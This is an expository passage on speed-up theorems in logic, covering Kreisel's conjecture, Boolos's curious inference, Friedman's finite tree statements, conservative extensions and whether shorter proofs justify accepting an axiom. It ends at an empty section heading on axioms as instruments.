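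Counting lines also allows a more extreme speed-up than counting symbols. Only finitely many sentences have proofs of at most m symbols in a theory U stronger than T. For those that T also proves, some function of m therefore bounds the length of their shortest proofs in T, even if no algorithm computes it. With lines, there may be no such function. U has an infinite speed-up over T in lines if, for some k, infinitely many theorems of T have proofs of at most k lines in U, but the number of lines they need in T is unbounded.

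To reason about all proofs with k lines, logicians look at their skeletons. A skeleton records the axiom schema or rule that justifies each line and the earlier lines it uses. If T has finitely many axiom schemas, there are finitely many skeletons with k lines. Each skeleton imposes equations on the formulas. For example, if line 5 follows from lines 2 and 4 by modus ponens, then line 4 must be "if (line 2), then (line 5)". When such equations have a solution, they have a most general one, which leaves blank every part of a formula that the equations do not determine. Pudlak uses this fact to show that any sentence φ with a k-line proof has a k-line proof whose formulas have depth at most a constant times k + |φ|. Depth ignores the length of terms such as SSS0, so the formulas may still be very long.

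In 1981 Richard Statman proved a counterpart to Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski's theorem for proofs counted in lines, and Buss later improved it. If T has finitely many axiom schemas and leaves α undecided, then T + α has an infinite speed-up over T in lines.

For example, let ν_j be the sentence 0 = 0 preceded by 2j negation signs. T proves α ∨ ν_j for every j, and T + α does so in three lines. Suppose T could also prove each of these sentences in at most m lines, and take j much larger than m + |α|. The most general proof with the same skeleton and a last line beginning "α or" has formulas too shallow to contain all 2j negation signs. Its last line is therefore α ∨ ¬…¬X, with fewer than 2j signs and a blank X. We may put any sentence into the blanks, so we choose 0 = 0 if the number of signs is odd and 0 = 1 if it is even. T then refutes ¬…¬X and so proves α, which contradicts the assumption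 that α is undecided.

The saving is small when proof length is counted in symbols. T can prove 0 = 0 and add the negation signs two at a time, which takes on the order of j² symbols. The three-line proof must contain ν_j, so it has more than 2j symbols. An infinite speed-up in lines may therefore be no more than quadratic in symbols, and a reasoner limited in the number of symbols it can use gains little from it.

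The example also depends on a calculus that has only a few schemas for negation. If every propositional tautology counts as an axiom, α ∨ ν_j can be derived from 0 = 0 in T in a fixed number of lines. A more robust version of Gödel's claim needs sentences that remain hard to prove even with all tautologies as axioms.

### Kreisel's conjecture

The sentences A(0), A(1), A(2), … differ only in a numeral, so negation signs cannot explain why some need more lines to prove than others. The numeral for n is 0 with n S's in front. Georg Kreisel conjectured that if, for some k, PA proves every one of these sentences in at most k lines, then PA also proves the single sentence "for all x, A(x)". Cavagnetto explains the idea in *Speed-up theorem and Kreisel's Conjecture*: when n is very large, a short proof of A(n) cannot use all the information in the numeral, so it should also work for other numbers.

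Pudlak reports an example by Matthias Baaz that connects Kreisel's conjecture with speed-up. T proves each instance of Con_T(x), and T + Con(T) proves them all in the same number of lines, by substituting the numeral for x. Suppose the conjecture holds for T. If T could also prove every instance within some fixed number of lines, then T would prove Con(T). A consistent T that contains PA cannot do this, so T + Con(T) has an infinite speed-up over T in lines.

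In 1973 Parikh proved the conjecture for a version of PA that expresses addition and multiplication by relations, so it has a formula meaning "x plus y is z" but no term x + y. Every term is then 0 or a variable, with some number of S's in front. Substituting one term into another adds their numbers of S's, so for fixed k and A, the statement "A(n) has a k-line proof" becomes a statement about n that involves only addition. If that statement is true for every n, PA proves that it is, because PA proves every true sentence about addition alone. Using a truth definition for formulas of limited depth, PA also proves that any instance with such a proof is true. It therefore proves A(x) for all x. Buss says that Parikh and Jan Krajíček between them proved Gödel's claim for languages whose function symbols all take a single argument, which excludes the usual two-argument symbols + and ·.

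The conjecture is sensitive to the choice of axioms. Buss describes a trick of William Craig's that replaces the axioms of PA with all sentences of the form

A ∧ (S^k 0 = S^k 0),

where k is the code of a proof of A in PA. An algorithm can recognise these axioms by reading off k and checking the proof. The theorems are the same as before, but each now has a proof with the same small number of lines, because the axiom contains the old proof disguised as a numeral. Kreisel's conjecture fails for this system, since every Con_PA(n) has a short proof in lines and the generalisation has no proof. Parikh excluded such systems by allowing only finitely many schemas.

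Buss also mentions adding every true equation for the sum or product of two numerals as an axiom. This has a similar effect. By Matiyasevich's theorem, Con_PA(n) is equivalent to the statement that a certain polynomial equation, with n as a constant, has a whole-number solution. Checking a solution takes a fixed number of additions and multiplications, and each now takes one line, however large the numbers.

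Logicians have settled several other cases:

- **Finitely many axioms.** Miyatake proved the conjecture for finite fragments of arithmetic in 1980. In Pudlak's version of the argument, we remove the lemmas from a k-line proof and treat the numeral as an unknown. Either the proof forces a particular numeral, which can happen only for n below some bound, or it works for every number from some point on.
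- **Restricted logic or induction.** Farmer (1992), in *The Kreisel Length-of-Proof Problem*, proved it for PA when the underlying logic has no schema for passing from "A(x) for all x" to A(t). Baaz proved it for arithmetic with induction limited to existential formulas.
- **Least numbers in place of induction.** Hrubeš (2008), in *Kreisel's Conjecture with minimality principle*, proved it for PA with the principle that any property some number has, a least number has. This system proves every induction axiom, but no fixed number of lines is enough for all of them.

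The question was still open for PA with + and · as function symbols and the usual induction schema when Buss gave a talk in 2021, and the online encyclopedia MathWorld lists it as a conjecture.

### A proof of Gödel's claim

Buss (1994), in *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs I*, gave what he calls the first publicly known proof of Gödel's claim. The proof establishes an infinite speed-up of Z_(i+1) over Z_i for calculi with + and · as function symbols, including those in which every tautology is an axiom. Buss found that bounded consistency statements did not seem to work here, so he used sentences asserting that they themselves need long proofs.

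We can see why such sentences work when the calculus has finitely many schemas. By the diagonal lemma, there is a formula λ(x) such that λ(j) amounts to the statement that λ(j) has no proof in Z_i of at most j lines. As with the sentences δ(N), a proof that short would make Z_i inconsistent, so any proof of λ(j) in Z_i needs more than j lines.

The proof of λ(j) in Z_i relies on a limit on formula depth, because there are infinitely many proofs of j lines and they cannot all be checked. If λ(j) had a proof of at most j lines, it would have one with formulas of limited depth. Z_i can define truth for formulas up to that depth and show that every such proof has a true conclusion. Then λ(j) would be true, so it would have no proof of at most j lines. This contradiction proves λ(j) in Z_i. Z_(i+1) can define truth for all formulas of Z_i, so it proves λ(x) for all x and then derives each λ(j)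 in the same number of lines for every j.

Buss notes that the depth argument also implies that a theory such as PA can prove, using a number of symbols polynomial in n, that it has no derivation of a contradiction in at most n lines. How many lines the theory needs to prove this is an open problem.

When proof length is counted in symbols, the gap for the sentences λ(j) is exponential. With j written in binary, the proof in Z_(i+1) has on the order of log j symbols, while the shortest proof in Z_i has more than j symbols and at most some power of j.

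Buss gave a second proof without self-reference, loosely based on Statman's method.

### Boolos's curious inference

In 1987 George Boolos published an example that needs neither codes for proofs nor a large numeral. It has five premises:

1. f(n, 1) = s1
2. f(1, sx) = ssf(1, x)
3. f(sn, sx) = f(n, f(sn, x))
4. D(1)
5. If D(x), then D(sx).

The conclusion is D(f(ssss1, ssss1)). We can read s as "the number after", so that ssss1 is 5, and D as any property that 1 has and that passes from each number to the next. The conclusion states that f(5, 5) has this property. Premises 1 to 3 make f grow extraordinarily fast:

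| | x = 1 | x = 2 | x = 3 | x = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f(1, x) | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| f(2, x) | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| f(3, x) | 2 | 4 | 16 | 65,536 |
| f(4, x) | 2 | 4 | 65,536 | a tower of 65,536 twos |

A tower of just five twos is 2^65,536, which has 19,729 digits.

The obvious first-order proof calculates f(5, 5) and applies premise 5 once to each number below it, starting from 1. A proof without lemmas needs at least as many applications, by an argument that Pudlak uses for a similar example. If the proof never applied premise 5 to some number i below f(5, 5), we could let D hold only of the numbers up to i. Everything the proof used would remain true, but its conclusion would be false.

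Lemmas shorten the proof, but it is still far too long to write out. Pudlak's bound implies that removing the lemmas from an m-symbol proof of this conclusion gives, at worst, a proof whose length is a tower of exponentials of height proportional to m. Since f(5, 5) is a tower whose height is far greater than f(4, 4), m must also be astronomically large. *Boolos's Curious Inference in Isabelle/HOL* (Ketland 2025) recounts that Boolos proved a lower bound for the system in Benson Mates's logic textbook, where any derivation of the conclusion has at least f(4, 4) symbols, the last entry in the table.

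Second-order logic allows a proof of a page or two. A set is inductive if it contains 1 and contains sx whenever it contains x. Let N be the set of things that belong to every inductive set. N is inductive, and every inductive set includes all of N. The main step is to show that f(n, x) is in N whenever n and x are.

For n = 1, f(1, 1) is s1 by premise 1, and s1 is in N. If f(1, x) is in N, then so is f(1, sx), by premise 2. The set of x for which f(1, x) is in N is therefore inductive and includes all of N. Now suppose that f(n, x) is in N for every x in N. Then f(sn, 1) is in N by premise 1, and if f(sn, x) is in N, so is f(sn, sx), by premise 3. So f(sn, x) is also in N for every x in N. By induction on n, f(n, x) is in N for all n and x in N, and in particular f(ssss1, ssss1) is in N. By premises 4 and 5, the set of things with property D is inductive, so everything in N has D, including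 f(ssss1, ssss1).

The proof is short because comprehension provides N and the other sets, so it never has to calculate f(5, 5). First-order logic with only the five premises cannot express "every inductive set". We could, however, add the comprehension principles as first-order axioms about sets, and the short proof would then work in first-order logic.

Boolos argued that no standard first-order system is a good idealisation of how people recognise logical consequences, because they readily see that the inference is valid. The example rules out the idea that they derive the conclusion in first-order logic from the premises alone, but not that they reason in a first-order way from further beliefs about numbers and sets.

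Ketland's more everyday example is that if 100 people each live in exactly one of 99 houses, two of them share a house. He estimates that a first-order proof of this that does not mention numbers or sets would probably have more than 10^8 symbols. That is too long for a person to write out. A computer could store it in about 100 megabytes, whereas no computer could store a derivation of f(4, 4) symbols.

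Several proof checkers have verified the short proof of Boolos's inference. Christoph Benzmüller and Chad Brown encoded it in Omega and Mizar in 2007, and Ketland later divided it into fourteen lemmas that Isabelle/HOL verified. *Who Finds the Short Proof?* (Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and colleagues, 2022) reports that none of the automatic higher-order provers tested could find the proof without help. When the researchers added two definitions, one of "inductive" and one stating that f(x, y) belongs to every inductive set, several provers found the lemmas and completed the proof. With a single combined definition, the prover E needed only a few milliseconds. The provers had lacked the right concept, which is hard to find by searching through formulas built from f, s and D. In *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic*, a 2026 account of the experiment, a person still supplies the definition.

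## Ordinary theorems, and stronger theories that prove nothing new

Logicians built most of the sentences discussed so far to study proof length. Harvey Friedman found speed-up in ordinary combinatorics, in statements about finite trees, although he too chose the details to make the proofs long.

### Sequences of trees

A rooted tree is a finite diagram that branches out from one point, its root. One tree embeds in another if we can match its points with different points of the other so that descendants remain descendants and two children of the same point go to separate branches. Joseph Kruskal proved in 1960 that in every infinite sequence of rooted trees, some tree embeds in a later one. Friedman's finite version limits the size of the trees:

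There is a number n such that, in every sequence of n trees whose kth tree has at most k + 10 points, some tree embeds in a later one.

Replacing 10 with smaller numbers gives a sense of how large n must be. With 1, a sequence that avoids an embedding has at most two trees: a root with one child, then a single point. With 2, it has at most five, for instance a root with two children followed by unbranched chains of four, three, two and one points. With 3, the longest sequence has at least 844,424,930,131,960 trees. Giroux (2026) proved this in *A Lower Bound for Kruskal’s Weak Tree Function* by constructing a sequence that long.

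PA proves Friedman's statement, because for a large enough n, checking every sequence of n trees is a finite calculation. But every PA proof of it has at least 2_1000 symbols, where 2_1000 is again a tower of 1000 twos. Second-order arithmetic, Z_2, has a proof of ordinary length. Suppose no n worked, so there were arbitrarily long sequences without an embedding. There are finitely many choices for the first tree, so at least one of them begins arbitrarily long such sequences. Fix that tree, choose the second in the same way, and continue. The result is an infinite sequence without an embedding, which contradicts Kruskal's theorem. This argument doesn't calculate n, but it relies on a theorem about all infinite sequences of trees, and PA has no variables for such sequences.

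PA still proves the statement when 10 is replaced by any other specific number, but it does not prove the statement for all numbers at once. Friedman's statement is therefore an instance of a sentence that PA leaves undecided, just as Con_PA(n) is an instance of Con(PA). *Truth and Speed-Up* (Fischer 2014) quotes Pudlak's remark that all concrete examples of speed-up arise in this way.

Friedman also has a bound for ACA_0 + Π¹₂-BI, a much stronger theory than PA. ACA_0 is second-order arithmetic with comprehension only for formulas that do not quantify over sets, and Π¹₂-BI is a strong principle of induction along infinite orderings. Each point of a tree now carries one of six labels, the kth tree has at most k points, and an embedding must preserve the labels. Friedman (2006), in *272:Sigma01/optimal*, states that every proof in ACA_0 + Π¹₂-BI that a suitable n exists has at least 2_1000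 symbols. Z_2 is stronger still, and again has a short proof from Kruskal's theorem.

The proofs are long because n is so large. Consider a program that tries n = 1, 2, 3 and so on until one works. A proof that a suitable n exists is in effect a proof that this program halts. The message *273:Sigma01/optimal/size* outlines how, if the theory can prove in at most 2_1000 symbols that a machine halts, Friedman obtains a sequence of trees without an embedding that is longer than the machine's run. The search program runs for at least n steps, so the theory needs more than 2_1000 symbols to prove that it halts.

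Andreas Weiermann remarked that 2_1000 is far smaller than Graham's number, an upper bound from combinatorics, and asked whether the proofs must also be longer than Graham's number. Friedman (2006), in *271:Clarification of Smith Article*, replied that this follows from his results with a small additional argument.

### Colourings and restricted induction

Suppose we give every n-element subset of {0, 1, …, N − 1} one of k colours. A set of numbers is homogeneous if all its n-element subsets have the same colour. It is large if it has at least as many elements as its smallest member, so {3, 5, 8} is large and {4, 5, 8} is not. The Paris–Harrington principle states that for all k, m and n there is an N such that every colouring has a large homogeneous set with at least m elements. Jeff Paris and Leo Harrington proved in 1977 that the principle is true but not provable in PA. When k, m and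 n are particular numbers, even Q proves that such an N exists, because the proof can check every colouring for a large enough N.

The amount of induction needed to prove these instances briefly grows with n, the number of elements in each subset. Let IΣ_j be PA with induction only for formulas that begin with an existential quantifier and have j alternating blocks of quantifiers. IΣ_(n−1) has proofs that follow an ordinary mathematical argument, and their length is at most a primitive recursive function of n and k. Freund (2016) proved in *Proof Lengths for Instances of the Paris-Harrington Principle* that IΣ_(n−2) has no comparably short proofs. Let F be a certain function that eventually exceeds every function PA can prove total. For every large enough n, there is a number of colours for which every proof in IΣ_(n−2) that N exists for m = n + 1 has a code of at least F(n − 3).

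The argument is simpler if we fix the amount of induction at IΣ_j and let only n grow. PA proves that whenever IΣ_j proves that some N exists, such an N does exist. This gives us a function g that takes a proof p in IΣ_j and the number n to a suitable N, and PA proves that g is total. If the codes of the proofs stayed below some function f that PA proves total, the smallest suitable N would be at most g(f(n), n), up to a harmless adjustment of g. PA proves that this bound is also a total function of n, but Paris and Harrington showed that the smallest N eventually exceeds every function PA proves total, so the codes of the proofs must do so too. To let the amount of induction grow with n, Freund uses a notion of proof, related to the slow consistency statement, that counts complex induction axioms as extremely long.

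| Statement | Theory in which proofs are long | Lower limit | Theory with much shorter proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trees of at most k + 10 points | PA | 2_1000 symbols | Z_2 |
| Trees of at most k points, six labels | ACA_0 + Π¹₂-BI | 2_1000 symbols | Z_2 |
| Paris–Harrington, number of colours depending on n | IΣ_(n−2) | code F(n − 3), for large n | IΣ_(n−1) |
| Paris–Harrington, eight colours | IΣ_(n−3) | code F(n − 4), for large n | IΣ_(n−1) |

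PA contains IΣ_(n−1) for every n, so the last two rows do not give lower limits for PA. Freund also points out that his theorem gives no specific n for which the proofs are long, and that the first such n might be too large to matter in practice. Friedman's theorem gives a specific number of symbols, but such numbers can depend on exactly how one writes proofs, whereas Freund's bound holds for any reasonable coding.

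Freund argues that his theorem also rules out natural proofs in IΣ_(n−2). If a single idea produced a proof for every n, we should be able to verify this by elementary methods. But we cannot use those methods to prove that a function growing like F is total, so we could not use them to verify that proofs this long exist for every n.

### Class theory over set theory

In each row of the table, the theory with the shorter proofs also proves new theorems. A conservative extension, by contrast, is a stronger theory that proves no new sentences in the language of the weaker one. Gödel–Bernays class theory (GB) is a conservative extension of ZF (here with the axiom of choice). GB has variables for classes as well as sets, and any formula that quantifies only over sets determines the class of sets that satisfy it. Any model of ZF becomes a model of GB if we take its definable collections as the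 classes. So if GB proves a sentence about sets, that sentence holds in every model of ZF, and ZF proves it too.

ZF proves every sentence about sets that GB proves, so a search for a ZF proof of such a sentence always succeeds. The speed-up of GB over ZF therefore has a computable bound, as does the speed-up of any conservative extension over the theory it extends.

The bound is nevertheless enormous. Pudlak proved in 1986 that GB has a proof of Con_ZF(2_n) whose length is polynomial in n. By the lower bound for bounded consistency statements, every ZF proof of it has at least on the order of (2_n)^ε symbols, for some ε > 0. A closer count reduces the length in GB to the order of n². So some theorems with GB proofs of m symbols have no ZF proof shorter than a tower of exponentials of height proportional to √m. Robert Solovay proved in 1990 that the gap is never larger than this, apart from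 the constant of proportionality. The number 2_6 has about 6 × 10^19,727 digits, and if ε were 1/100, (2_6)^ε would still have about 6 × 10^19,725 digits.

GB's short proofs use an initial segment of the numbers on which GB can prove ZF consistent. Let I(x) be the formula "there is a class that correctly records which formulas of depth at most x about sets are true". GB proves I(0). It also proves that I(x) implies I(x + 1), because comprehension gives the class for depth x + 1 from the class for depth x. GB therefore proves I(n) for each particular number n, but not I(x) for all x at once, because induction in GB applies only to formulas that do not quantify over classes, and I(x) begins with "there is a class". Logicians call the initial segment that I(x) defines a cut.

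If I(x) holds, GB can use the class for depth x in place of the truth definition in the earlier proof of Con_T(n). Hence GB proves

for every x, if I(x), then Con_ZF(x).

If GB could also prove that I holds of every number, it would prove Con(ZF). Con(ZF) is a sentence about sets, so ZF would prove it too, which is impossible if ZF is consistent.

To obtain Con_ZF(2_n) in GB, we need a short proof of I(2_n). Going from each number to the next would take 2_n steps. But from any cut I we can define a smaller cut J that is closed under addition, as in the proofs of Con_T(n). Let K(x) be the formula J(2^x). K holds of 0, because J holds of 1. If K holds of x, then J holds of 2^x, and therefore of 2^x + 2^x = 2^(x+1). This means that K holds of x + 1. So K is a cut, and K(x) implies I(2^x).

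Repeating the construction n + 1 times gives cuts K_1, K_2, …, K_(n+1), each obtained from the one before. K_(n+1) holds of 0, so K_n holds of 1, K_(n−1) of 2, K_(n−2) of 4, K_(n−3) of 16, and so on until we reach I(2_n). Rewriting the formulas as in the truth definitions keeps the whole proof polynomial in n. We need a new formula for each level of the tower because, as Fischer notes, in general no cut closed under exponentiation is definable.

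ACA_0 is likewise conservative over PA, and Solovay showed by the same method that its speed-up is a tower of exponentials. *ACA, Conservativeness, Speed-up, etc* (Solovay 2002) quotes a simpler example of Friedman's, in which the gap is exponential. A proof in PA that IΣ_n is consistent takes at least n bits. By Gödel's second theorem, the proof must use an induction axiom that IΣ_n lacks, and for large n such an axiom is long because it has many quantifiers. ACA_0 can prove the consistency of IΣ_(2^n) in at most a constant times n bits.

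### Induction and finitary reasoning

Primitive recursive arithmetic, or PRA, has a symbol for every primitive recursive function and uses induction only for formulas without quantifiers. Many logicians regard it as a formal version of the finitary reasoning with which David Hilbert hoped to justify the rest of mathematics. The theory IΣ₁ allows induction for formulas of the form "there is a y such that…", but PRA proves every equation between primitive recursive functions that IΣ₁ proves. Patrick Caldon and Aleksandar Ignjatović showed in *On mathematical instrumentalism* (2005) that some of these equations have proofs in IΣ₁ that are shorter than any proof in PRA by a tower of exponentials.

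In *Hilbert's Program Then and Now*, Zach explains how results of this kind continue Hilbert's programme. An algorithm turns each proof in the stronger theory into a proof in the weaker one, and the weaker theory proves that the algorithm works. Someone who accepts only finitary reasoning can then accept certain theorems of the stronger theory, because each has a finitary proof. Because of the speed-up, this person may have to accept a theorem without ever being able to write down its finitary proof.

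Caldon and Ignjatović found that adding principles like weak König's lemma to IΣ₁ gives at most a polynomial speed-up, even though the lemma is enough to prove many theorems of analysis. The lemma states that every infinite tree of finite sequences of 0s and 1s has an infinite path.

### Truth predicates

Arithmetic cannot define its own truth, but we can add a truth predicate T to PA and give axioms for it. The choice of axioms determines how much T shortens the proofs of arithmetical sentences.

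The simplest choice is to add "T(⌜φ⌝) if and only if φ" for each arithmetical sentence φ. Fischer showed that this gives at most a polynomial speed-up. In a proof of m symbols, we can replace T by the arithmetical definition of truth for formulas of depth at most m. PA proves each of the new axioms for this definition in polynomially many symbols, so adding these proofs gives a complete proof in PA. The speed-up is still at most polynomial if we also allow induction for formulas containing T.

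Compositional axioms are more general. One states, for all arithmetical sentences at once, that a conjunction is true exactly when both its parts are. The theory CT⁻ adds these axioms to PA but allows no induction for formulas containing T. Graham Leigh showed in *Conservativity for theories of compositional truth via cut elimination* (2013) that the speed-up of CT⁻ over PA is at most a tower of exponentials. Fischer knew that the method of cuts could not produce a speed-up for CT⁻, because PA can interpret the theory, but left open whether there was one. *Truth and Feasible Reducibility* (2019) showed that the speed-up is at most polynomial.

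| What we add to PA | New arithmetical theorems | Speed-up over PA |
|---|---|---|
| "T(⌜φ⌝) if and only if φ" for each φ | none | at most polynomial |
| Compositional axioms (CT⁻) | none | at most polynomial |
| CT⁻ and "all axioms of PA are true" | none | a tower of exponentials |
| CT⁻ and induction for formulas containing T | Con(PA) and others | beyond every computable bound |

The second and third rows differ by one sentence, the generalisation that all axioms of PA are true. CT⁻ proves that each axiom is true, but it doesn't prove the generalisation. Adding it lets the theory prove PA consistent on a cut, by the argument for GB, but yields no new arithmetical theorems. If the underlying theory has only finitely many axioms, CT⁻ can prove that they are all true by taking them one at a time. In that case, as *Truth and Feasible Reducibility* notes, the compositional axioms alone give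 a speed-up of more than any fixed number of iterated exponentials.

Fischer takes such a speed-up as a sign that T adds expressive power. The statement that PA is consistent on the cut is a generalisation that arithmetic cannot formulate without T, and it gives short proofs of the bounded consistency statements. One can object that these statements are about proofs rather than ordinary arithmetic. Fischer replies that consistency is closely connected with truth, and that more natural sentences might also have shorter proofs, but he gives no example.

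### Different axioms for the same decidable theory

Very large gaps in proof length can also occur in decidable theories. In March 2026, Daoud and Pakhomov found a double exponential gap between two sets of axioms for Presburger arithmetic, the arithmetic of addition. Both sets start from the same few basic axioms. One adds induction for all formulas in the language of addition, while the other adds, for each prime p, an axiom that every number leaves one of the remainders 0, 1, …, p − 1 on division by p.

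The gap appears with the sentence

"every number x can be divided, with a remainder, by every y from 1 to 2^(2^i)".

Presburger arithmetic has no symbol for multiplication, but it can define multiplication by a bounded factor in stages. Any y up to 2^(2^i) can be written as a·b + c, where a, b and c are at most 2^(2^(i−1)). Then x·y is (x·a)·b + x·c, which only multiplies by the smaller factors. Each stage uses the previous one four times, and the rewriting used for truth definitions again keeps the formula's length polynomial in i.

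With induction, the proof is short. Dividing zero by y gives quotient zero and remainder zero. If x leaves remainder r when divided by y, then x + 1 leaves remainder r + 1, unless r + 1 equals y, in which case the quotient goes up by one and the remainder is zero. The proof has the same form for every i and only the formula for multiplication changes, so its length is polynomial in i.

Without induction, every proof must use the axiom for some prime larger than 2^(2^(i−1)). The axioms for smaller primes do not imply the sentence, because they also hold in structures with extra elements that cannot be written as a multiple of a larger prime plus a remainder smaller than that prime. The axiom for p contains a sum of p terms for each of the p possible remainders, so it has on the order of p² symbols. At i = 10, the prime must exceed 2^512, so this axiom alone has more than 10^154 symbols.

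Daoud and Pakhomov found a similar gap between two sets of axioms for the real numbers with addition and multiplication. The first has a separate axiom for each odd degree, saying that every polynomial of that degree has a root. The second uses a version of the least upper bound principle for all definable sets. Their example is the statement that 2 has a yth root for every whole number y from 2 to 2^(2^n). It has a short proof from the least upper bound principle, but any proof from the first set must use an axiom for polynomials of degree greater than half of 2^(2^n).

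These theories leave no sentence undecided, so the examples cannot be instances of undecided sentences, as Friedman's tree statement is. Because the theories are decidable, the gaps have computable bounds. For Presburger arithmetic the bound is the triple exponential already mentioned, and Daoud and Pakhomov conjecture that some fixed number of iterated exponentials bounds the gap for the real numbers.

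### Famous theorems and conjectures

None of these results gives a lower bound on the length of proofs of a famous theorem in a theory such as ZF. Pudlak says the ideal result would show that ZF has no short proof of the four colour theorem, whose known proofs are all long, or of the conjecture P ≠ NP, which has no known proof. He calls this a very distant goal. Logicians can prove lower bounds for artificial statements in strong theories and for natural statements in very weak systems. For example, some simple tautologies have only exponentially long proofs in resolution, a system that many automatic provers use. Friedman's tree statement is closer to ordinary mathematics, but it has a short proof in ZF because ZF proves Kruskal's theorem.

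The length of a theorem's known proofs is a poor guide to the length of its shortest proof. Calude and Staiger mention the theorem that no general formula in radicals solves equations of the fifth degree or higher. Paolo Ruffini's original proof was 500 pages long, but Niels Henrik Abel later proved the theorem in nine.

A theorem can be provable in a weak theory and still have no practical proof there. Zach reports Friedman's conjecture that elementary arithmetic can prove every theorem in the *Annals of Mathematics* whose statement involves only finite objects. Even if this is true, some of the proofs might be far too long to write down.

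Pudlak adds that a lower bound on proof length in ZF might not explain why a problem is hard. Suppose somebody showed that P ≠ NP has no feasible proof in ZF. Adding a plausible axiom such as Con(ZF) might still make a short proof possible, and we would not know why nobody had found it. He suggests also studying weaker theories to learn which are adequate for which problems.

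## Whether shorter proofs are a reason to accept an axiom

Suppose a reasoner accepts a theory T and has a proof budget of B symbols. An argument for accepting a further axiom α might go like this:

1. The reasoner wants to establish as many true sentences as it can with proofs of at most B symbols.
2. Some theorems of T have proofs that short in T + α but not in T.
3. So the reasoner has a reason to accept α.

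The second premise is easy to satisfy. If T contains Q, Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski's theorem guarantees such theorems for any undecided sentence α, given a suitable B. But the conclusion does not follow, because T + α also has short proofs of sentences that T does not prove, and some of these may be false. The reasoner cannot simply discard them, since no algorithm can determine, for every theorem of T + α, whether T also proves it.

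### A false axiom that shortens proofs

Let T be PA and let α be ¬Con(PA), the statement that PA has a proof of a contradiction. This axiom is false because PA is consistent, but adding it to PA creates no contradiction because PA does not prove Con(PA). Since PA does not prove ¬Con(PA) either, the theorem applies. For every computable function f, some theorem of PA has a proof of some length n using the false axiom, but no proof of length f(n) or less in PA alone.

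These theorems include sentences of the form "if PA is consistent, then ψ". The new axiom contradicts "PA is consistent", so each of these sentences has a three-line proof, whatever ψ is. PA proves such a sentence only when ψ follows from Con(PA), and the proof in PA may be enormously long. But the same three-line argument also proves "if PA is consistent, then 0 = 1", which is false.

Adding either the true axiom Con(PA) or the false axiom ¬Con(PA) to PA shortens some proofs beyond every computable bound. A reasoner that judged axioms only by speed-up would have as much reason to accept one as the other, so speed-up alone is no evidence that an axiom is true.

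### What consistency guarantees

PA + ¬Con(PA) is at least consistent, and this rules out many errors. Let S be any consistent theory that contains Q.

Suppose S proved a false bounded sentence φ. Then ¬φ is true and a finite check establishes it, so Q proves ¬φ. S would then prove both φ and ¬φ, which is impossible.

S also proves no false universal sentence of the form "every number passes this check", where the check is finite for each number. If it did, some number n would fail the check, but S would prove "n passes" by substitution. That is a false bounded sentence, and we have just seen that S proves none.

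Zach traces the argument for universal sentences to a 1928 paper by Hilbert. The argument does not depend on what the axioms of S are about or whether they are true. For example, if any consistent extension of Q proves Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, then the conjecture is true.

The argument fails for existence claims. Suppose S proves that some number passes a check, although none does. Q proves "0 fails", "1 fails", "2 fails" and so on, but no finite collection of these contradicts the claim that some number passes. For example, PA + ¬Con(PA) proves that some number codes a contradiction in PA, but refutes this for each particular number. A reasoner that relied on this theory would conclude that a program searching for a contradiction in PA eventually halts, and might wait for it forever.

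An existence claim with a stated limit is safe because it is a bounded sentence. Hilbert's *On the infinite* (1926) compares claims with and without a limit, using the largest prime then known, a 39-digit number p. Euclid's method proves that there is another prime between p + 1 and p! + 1, which leaves a finite range to check. The claim "There is a prime greater than p" has no upper limit, and Hilbert considered it a step into the infinite.

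The false axiom ¬Con(PA) is also much less useful for proving universal sentences than its overall speed-up suggests. Suppose PA + ¬Con(PA) proves a universal sentence π. Then PA + ¬π proves Con(PA). If ¬π is true, some number is a counterexample to π, and PA can verify this, so PA proves ¬π. This implication is itself provable in PA, so PA + ¬π proves that ¬π is a theorem of PA. Together with Con(PA), this implies that PA + ¬π is consistent. PA + ¬π therefore proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's second theorem it is inconsistent, and PA already proves π. Each step lengthens the proof at most polynomially, so ¬Con(PA) yields no new universal theorems and shortens the proofs of existing ones by at most a polynomial.

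Even an axiom that shortens proofs of universal sentences may be false. An example is "PA is consistent, but PA + Con(PA) is not". It implies Con(PA), so it gives all the short proofs that Con(PA) gives. If PA + Con(PA) is consistent, the axiom is false, but by Gödel's second theorem adding it to PA creates no contradiction.

| Axiom added to PA | True? | Speed-up for universal sentences | Proves false existence claims? |
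|---|---|---|---|
| Con(PA) | yes | beyond every computable bound | no |
| ¬Con(PA) | no | at most polynomial | yes |
| Con(PA), and PA + Con(PA) is inconsistent | no | beyond every computable bound | yes |

### Short proofs as evidence

Gödel thought that shorter proofs could support an axiom. *On Forms of Justification in Set Theory* (Barton, Ternullo and Venturi, 2020) quotes a 1947 passage in which he suggests judging a new axiom of set theory by its success. He gives particular weight to consequences that can be proved without the axiom but have simpler proofs with it that are easier to find, and to cases where one proof replaces many. Proving such consequences without the axiom is like confirming the predictions of a scientific hypothesis by an independent method.

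Checking consequences of α against T can expose only an inconsistency in T + α, because the prediction fails only if T refutes a consequence of α. For example, if PA is consistent, then so is PA + ¬Con(PA), so ¬Con(PA) would pass every such test against PA.

For some axioms, evidence of consistency is enough. If α is a universal sentence about numbers and T + α is consistent, then α is true, by the argument above, so evidence that PA + Con(PA) is consistent is also evidence for Con(PA). But the axiom of choice and the large cardinal axioms are not sentences of this kind, and they could be consistent with the other axioms without being true.

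But Gödel asked for more than the absence of conflict. The three-line proofs from ¬Con(PA) do not explain or unify anything, since they work equally well for every ψ. The third axiom in the table does better, but only because of its first half, Con(PA). The false second half shortens the proofs of universal sentences by at most a further polynomial, so a defender of Gödel can say that the evidence supports Con(PA) alone, just as scientists accept a successful theory without accepting an idle claim attached to it.

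Philosophers call support for an axiom extrinsic if it comes from the axiom's consequences, and intrinsic if it comes from the concept of a set. Penelope Maddy has argued that all fundamental support is extrinsic. Mary Tiles objects that it is circular to justify the foundations of mathematics by the theorems they are meant to support. William Tait says that accepting an axiom of set theory as true because of its success is like adding points at infinity to Euclidean space because they are useful. In his view, success would at most make it probable that the axiom follows from the concept of a set.

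Tiles's objection is weaker for the consequences that Gödel emphasised, because they can also be proved without the new axiom. The objection also isn't limited to new axioms. In *Believing the Axioms. I*, Maddy points out that the line between intrinsic and extrinsic support does not separate the standard axioms of set theory from the proposed additions. Someone who rejected all extrinsic support might have to give up axioms that most mathematicians use.

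### Axioms as instruments

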